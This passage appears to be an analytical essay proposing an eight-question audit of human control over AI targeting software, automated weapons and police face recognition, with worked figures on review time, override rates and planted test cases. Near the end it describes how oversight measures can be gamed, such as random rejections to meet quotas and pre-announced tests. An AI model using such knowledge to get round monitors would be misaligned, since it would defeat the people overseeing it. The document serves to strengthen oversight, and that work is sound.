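These criteria were written for weapons, but most also suit targeting software and face recognition. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adds indicators that an auditor could measure. The paper is about software security, and it proposes the indicators without testing them.

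This procedure combines these sources into eight questions. It tests only whether people control a system, so an army could pass and still use that control to choose unlawful targets.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What exactly does the person decide? | Standing orders, default settings and observation of a normal shift |
| What had the machine settled earlier? | Thresholds, the number of items at each stage and a random sample of what the software discarded |
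| How much review time does each recommendation get? | Staff rosters, the number of recommendations and time-stamped logs |
| What does the reviewer know independently of the machine? | The origin and age of each source, and judgements recorded before the machine's answer appeared |
| Can the reviewer refuse without penalty? | Past refusals and what happened to the people who made them |
| Can anyone stop the action? | Timed drills, including some with the radio link cut |
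| What limits apply to area, duration and type of target? | The settings for each mission, and tests of what happens at the limits |
| Do records trace the decision? | An inspector's attempt to reconstruct past decisions chosen at random |

### The decision and what came before it

The inspector should write the person's decision as a full sentence, such as "a major approves each strike after looking at a picture taken that day". An organisation that can only say "a human is in the loop" has not yet made a testable claim.

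A person may formally decide to fire a weapon without really making the decision, as when someone fires whenever a light bulb comes on. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if people merely rubber-stamp the machine's choices, an autonomous weapon could be "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. An inspector therefore has to watch people work as well as read their orders. The inspector also has to check the machine's settings, since some weapons can act alone and wait for approval only because a policy requires it.

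A claim that people review every recommendation doesn't cover anything the software didn't recommend. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, not only on their competence. The inspector should ask who set the threshold for making a recommendation, who last changed it and why. A change made because the list of recommendations was too short is a warning sign.

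### Review time

Average review time is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours they work, divided by the number of recommendations. Suppose 20 reviewers work 12 hours each on 1,000 targets:

20 × 12 × 60 minutes ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes per target

That figure means little until someone has measured how long a competent reviewer needs. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, these 20 people can check 480 targets, and the other 520 will get an inadequate check or none.

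The average can also hide a great deal:

- **Breaks and other duties.** If reviewers spend half their shift in briefings, 14.4 minutes becomes 7.2.
- **Bursts.** If 500 of the targets arrive in the first two hours and need an answer at once, each gets 4.8 minutes.
- **Uneven attention.** Reviewers could spend one minute on each of 900 targets and two and a quarter hours on each of the other 100. The average would still be 14.4 minutes, but the median would be one minute.
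- **Bottlenecks.** If a single commander must approve all 1,000 in a 12-hour shift, that person has 43 seconds for each.

Ghanem recommends comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision. When a competent review would take longer than the time available, he argues, the organisation should stop calling the arrangement approval. It should either let the machine act within limits that a named person has set in advance, or not automate the action. Letting the machine act within such limits is more honest than keeping a reviewer who can't do the job, but it is acceptable only if the limits are good enough. Ghanem would generally reserve this option for actions that people can reverse or whose correctness they can check independently, which rules out most air strikes.

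### Independent information

The inspector should note the date of each piece of evidence and trace it to its origin, since two screens that display the same database are one source. A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers read the same record, which is a weakness of the "second pair of eyes" that The Cove proposes for riskier strikes.

DiNapoli argues that human control does not require a person to go through all the data the machine has processed, just as a conductor does not have to play every instrument. That is right, and nobody could go through it all anyway. But a conductor can hear a wrong note, and the person reviewing a target needs a similar way to notice the software's errors, such as a recent photograph that did not pass through the software.

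One way to measure independence is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. The log then shows how often the two differed and how often reviewers switched to the machine's answer. If they switch in nearly every such case, they are probably adding little, unless the machine is much better than they are.

### Refusing and stopping

Nearly every organisation gives its reviewers a formal right to refuse, but whether they can use it depends on working conditions that seldom appear in the rules. Rejecting a target may require a 20-minute form while approving it takes one click, or a superior may expect a fixed number of targets by morning. An inspector should interview reviewers away from their commanders and find out what happened to the last few people who refused. If nobody has ever refused, it could be because reviewers had no reason to or because they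 were afraid to.

A stop button has a similar problem, because it may stop only the next attack. DiNapoli describes a person overseeing a swarm of drones who can't follow each one but can correct the swarm after learning that some drones acted against her intent. He counts this as control over the system. It may be, but the correction comes too late for anyone those drones have already hit, so anyone who claims that a person can intervene should specify which attack that person can prevent.

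Drills can test much of a claim of human control. If an operator takes eight seconds to notice a mistake and four to send the order, and the signal takes three seconds to arrive, the operator can't stop anything that happens within 15 seconds of the mistake. Boulanin and colleagues report delays between an operator's decision and the weapon's response that range from milliseconds to minutes. Drills make the system look better than it is when the operator expects them or when nobody jams the link. Boulanin and colleagues recommend stricter limits on the weapon itself where an enemy can cut the link.

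Kwik notes that experts disagree about whether a live link is necessary, but the procedure doesn't need to settle that dispute. Without a link, the answer to "Can anyone stop the action?" is no, so the claim of control has to rest on the limits.

### Limits and records

Multiplying a weapon's search area by its search time gives a rough measure of how much the two limits together restrict it. A drone that searches 4 square kilometres for half an hour covers 2 square-kilometre-hours, while one that searches 100 square kilometres for six hours covers 600. If civilian vehicles that resemble the target are equally common in both areas, the second drone will have, on average, 300 times as many chances to mistake one for the target. Both drones have limits, so readers learn very little from a statement that a weapon is "limited in space and time" unless it gives the numbers.

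Article 36 wants reviewers to weigh these limits against the target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. A broad profile calls for a smaller area and a shorter time. The inspector should ask what else fits the profile, including people. Even a precise profile cannot reflect every change in legal status, since a soldier who surrenders may produce much the same sensor readings as before.

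Software has equivalent limits. A watchlist can be long or short, and an approval or an intelligence record can have an expiry date.

Records should allow someone who was not present to reconstruct the decision. The Cove suggests that after each strike based on an AI recommendation, units record the model, its confidence score, the evidence used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. Recording what was on the reviewer's screen, and when, would also help. A record that someone wrote after a strike went wrong is much weaker evidence than one the system made automatically at the time.

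### What a low override rate means

Suppose reviewers reject 10 of 1,000 recommendations, an override rate of 1%. Assuming they never reject a correct recommendation, at least two very different situations could produce that rate.

| | Accurate system, careful reviewers | Inaccurate system, passive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 | 10 |
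| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 0 | 90 |
| Expected catches among 50 planted false cases | 50 | 5 |

The last row shows how to tell them apart. An inspector secretly adds cases known to be wrong and counts how many the reviewers reject. Airport security already tests screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

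If reviewers catch none of 50 planted cases, their true catch rate is probably below 6%. At a catch rate of 6%, each case would have a 94% chance of getting through, and all 50 would get through about 4.5% of the time (0.94^50). A higher catch rate would make this even less likely. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*.

Conversely, reviewers who catch all 50 cases probably have a catch rate above 94%. If they catch 40, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 66% to 90%. The inspector should also spread the cases over many reviewers and shifts, or the result will apply only to the people on duty during the test.

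The shortcut also applies to items the software discarded. If an inspector examines 500 of them at random and finds no mistakes, the error rate among discarded items is probably below 0.6%. But if the software discarded a million items, up to 6,000 of them could still be mistakes.

### Planting cases properly

A reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 50 false cases, so the test also needs planted cases that are correct. Together, the two kinds make it possible to estimate how often the machine itself is wrong. Let *c* be the share of wrong cases that reviewers reject, *a* the share of correct cases they reject, and *o* the override rate on real recommendations. If a share *e* of the real recommendations is wrong, then

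*o* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *a*, so *e* = (*o* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*)

Suppose reviewers reject 60% of the planted wrong cases, 1% of the planted correct ones and 3% of real recommendations. Then about 3.4% of the real recommendations are wrong. Out of every 1,000, reviewers catch about 20 of the 34 mistakes and approve the other 14.

This works only if reviewers catch real mistakes as often as planted ones, and they may well not. Inspectors tend to plant mistakes they can think of, while the machine's real mistakes may be the kind that also fool people. To measure the difference, Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the machine's own mistakes by their miss rate on mistakes from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means they miss both kinds equally often. If the ratio here were 2, reviewers would miss 80% of the real mistakes instead of 40%. The same override rate would then imply about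 105 mistakes in 1,000, with 84 approved instead of 14.

Estimating the ratio requires finding real mistakes that the reviewers approved. A separate team could investigate a random sample of approved recommendations using fresh sources. This is slow and expensive, but without it a good score on planted cases could be badly misleading.

A test that plants errors in targeting files should probably include files that lack something important, such as a recent picture of the site. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. People may miss different kinds of errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the results don't show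 whether the best system was better at telling errors from sound passages or just flagged more passages.

Planting false cases also changes the behaviour the test measures, because reviewers who find more mistakes are likely to look harder. If a system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, adding 50 false cases raises the share of wrong ones from 1% to nearly 6%. The inspector can reduce this effect by spreading the 50 over several weeks. An organisation that wants alert reviewers might prefer to keep the effect, which is partly why Ghanem recommends planted faults.

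In a military system, a planted target could get someone killed if it reaches the people who plan strikes. Every planted case therefore needs a block that stops it before then, and testers should check that the block works before they plant any cases. Replaying old cases at their original speed in a separate room is safer, but reviewers will know that their decisions have no consequences.

### Three claims put to the test

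The table applies the questions to a ship's gun in automatic mode, a list of targets for an air campaign, and a live face-recognition alert.

| | Ship's missile defence | Targeting list | Face-recognition alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's decision | When to switch on automatic mode | Whether to approve each target | Whether to stop a passer-by |
| Settled by the machine | Which objects to fire at | Which sites reach the list, and in what order | Which faces trigger an alert |
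| Review time | None for each target | 14.4 minutes on the assumed staffing | Under a minute |
| Independent information | Flight plans and radio contact | A recent picture, if someone gets one | The person's answers and documents |
| Refusal | Captain can leave the mode off | Depends on the pressure to fill the list | Officer can let the person pass |
| Stopping | Only within seconds | Until nobody can recall the weapon | At any time |
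| Limits | Gun's range, hours in the mode, closed airspace | Permitted target types, age of the intelligence | Place, hours and length of the watchlist |
| Records needed | Sensor data and times of switching | Who saw which evidence, and for how long | Alerts that officers rejected, as well as stops |

The ship's crew have about ten seconds, so a claim that a human approves each shot would fail, but a claim that the captain decides when and where the gun may fire could pass. Boulanin and colleagues use almost the same example, a ship facing many missiles at once, and conclude that stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings must make up for what the crew cannot do.

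Those limits can be measured. If one friendly aircraft comes within range every two hours on average, a captain who uses automatic mode for 20 minutes during an attack exposes about 0.17 aircraft to it, compared with 12 if the captain leaves it on all day. The inspector should therefore ask for records of when the crew switched the mode on and off, and for tests of how the gun responds to a simulated airliner.

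DiNapoli would also count the work of the engineers who designed and tested such a gun as human control. He argues that more control at one stage can make up for less at another. Boulanin and colleagues partly disagree, holding that earlier work cannot replace control at the point of use. The difference hardly matters for the ship, where the captain still makes a decision at the time, but it matters much more for a drone that searches for hours.

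The targeting list appears to allow more human control, since a person decides on every target and 14.4 minutes is enough to compare a site with a new photograph. But the review adds little if reviewers spend that time rereading the same faulty record the software used, as may have happened with the school in Minab. An inspector could test for this by adding sites to the list whose recorded use is out of date, such as a barracks that has become a clinic. The Pentagon has published too little about the actual strike to answer the questions about review time and refusal, so the claim of human control remains unproven on both.

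When police use face recognition on a street, the time officers have to review an alert depends on how fast the person is walking. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 70 metres in 50 seconds, and adding officers doesn't extend that time. An officer can still ask the person who they are, but the harm to an innocent person begins with the stop. The police would therefore need to show how many false alerts officers reject by looking, before stopping anyone.

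False alerts are too rare in real use to measure how often officers catch them. The Metropolitan Police reported ten in a year, so collecting 50 would take five years at that rate. Showing officers 50 pairs of similar faces belonging to different people, mixed with true matches, would take an afternoon.

### Inspecting a secret system

Armed forces have good reasons to hide how they find targets, and the law requires them to disclose little. Article 36 (2016) notes that states need not share their legal reviews of new weapons, that no international body oversees these reviews and that there is no agreed standard for them. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes how nine countries conduct theirs, using each government's answers to a questionnaire. The answers are useful for learning about procedures but can't show how well governments follow them.

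People outside the chain of command can inspect a system even if it is secret. DiNapoli notes that US law already requires the Pentagon's head of operational testing to report to Congress on whether tests were adequate and the equipment effective. A parliament could similarly let a small team of cleared inspectors examine how people review targets. Data protection regulators could do the same for police and border systems. The inspectors would have to choose the samples themselves, because an agency will pick examples that reflect well on it. They would also have to keep the planted cases secret and replace them regularly because, as Ghanem warns, anyone who learns the test set can prepare for it.

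The public could then see a few totals, such as the number of recommendations, the hours of review, the override rate and the results on planted cases. These would reveal very little about sensors or sources. A low catch rate on planted cases might encourage an enemy to use decoys, so an army could reasonably delay publication by some months.

Logs can prove more than official statements can. A good log shows which version of the software ran, what appeared on the screen, how long it stayed there and who clicked, but not what the person was thinking. To help inspectors detect later changes, the agency could give them a digital fingerprint of each day's log, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone altered the log, the code would no longer match. The fingerprint would not prove that the log was complete or accurate to begin with.

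A dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, shows what happens without such records. A UN report in 2021 described its possible use in Libya against retreating forces without a data link to an operator. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputed this and says that a human operator performs its strikes. A log could show whether a link existed, but to settle the dispute, investigators would also need to know whether an operator had chosen the target before the link was lost.

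Test results also go out of date. If a model changes every few months, an inspection from two years ago may describe a different system. Article 36 calls for a new review when a software change could alter how people control a weapon, or when someone connects an existing drone to a separate program that picks its targets. The Cove raises the question of whether decision-support software also needs a new review when its maker updates, retrains or replaces the model.

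When an organisation refuses to answer, an outsider should record the claim as unproven. It would be unfair to call the claim false, since a careful army may also be secretive, but accepting it as true would let organisations pass most easily by withholding information.

### When the checklist becomes a formality

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control while the reviewer lacks the time, evidence or authority to exercise it. An eight-item checklist could become part of such an arrangement, because checklists are easy to complete without thinking.

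The Cove's proposals face this risk. In one, an operator reads out a recommendation with its confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike. This might make a tired commander notice that the data came from an unfamiliar source, but by the two-hundredth strike the commander might acknowledge the items without thinking about them. In another proposal, the legal officer asks what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds. This is a much better question, but it becomes less useful once everyone has a stock answer. The Cove warns that an institution can get the procedure right while its people stop thinking clearly.

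*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends examining near misses, the quality of overrides and whether reviewers were actually able to change outcomes. These measures are harder to fake than a signature, but people can still game them. For example, if an army ordered its reviewers to reject at least 5% of targets, they could meet the quota by rejecting 5% at random.

Tests that plant known mistakes among the cases are harder to manipulate, because reviewers can do well only by rejecting wrong cases more often than correct ones. An organisation could still announce the test a week ahead or plant mistakes so obvious that anyone would spot them. This is the main reason to have someone who does not answer to the commander choose the cases.

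Commanders may also object that they cannot spare the time in a war. At 14.4 minutes each, 50 planted cases would take 12 hours of review, or 5% of the 240 hours that the 20 reviewers work in a day. Spread over a month, the cases would take well under 1% of the reviewers' time.
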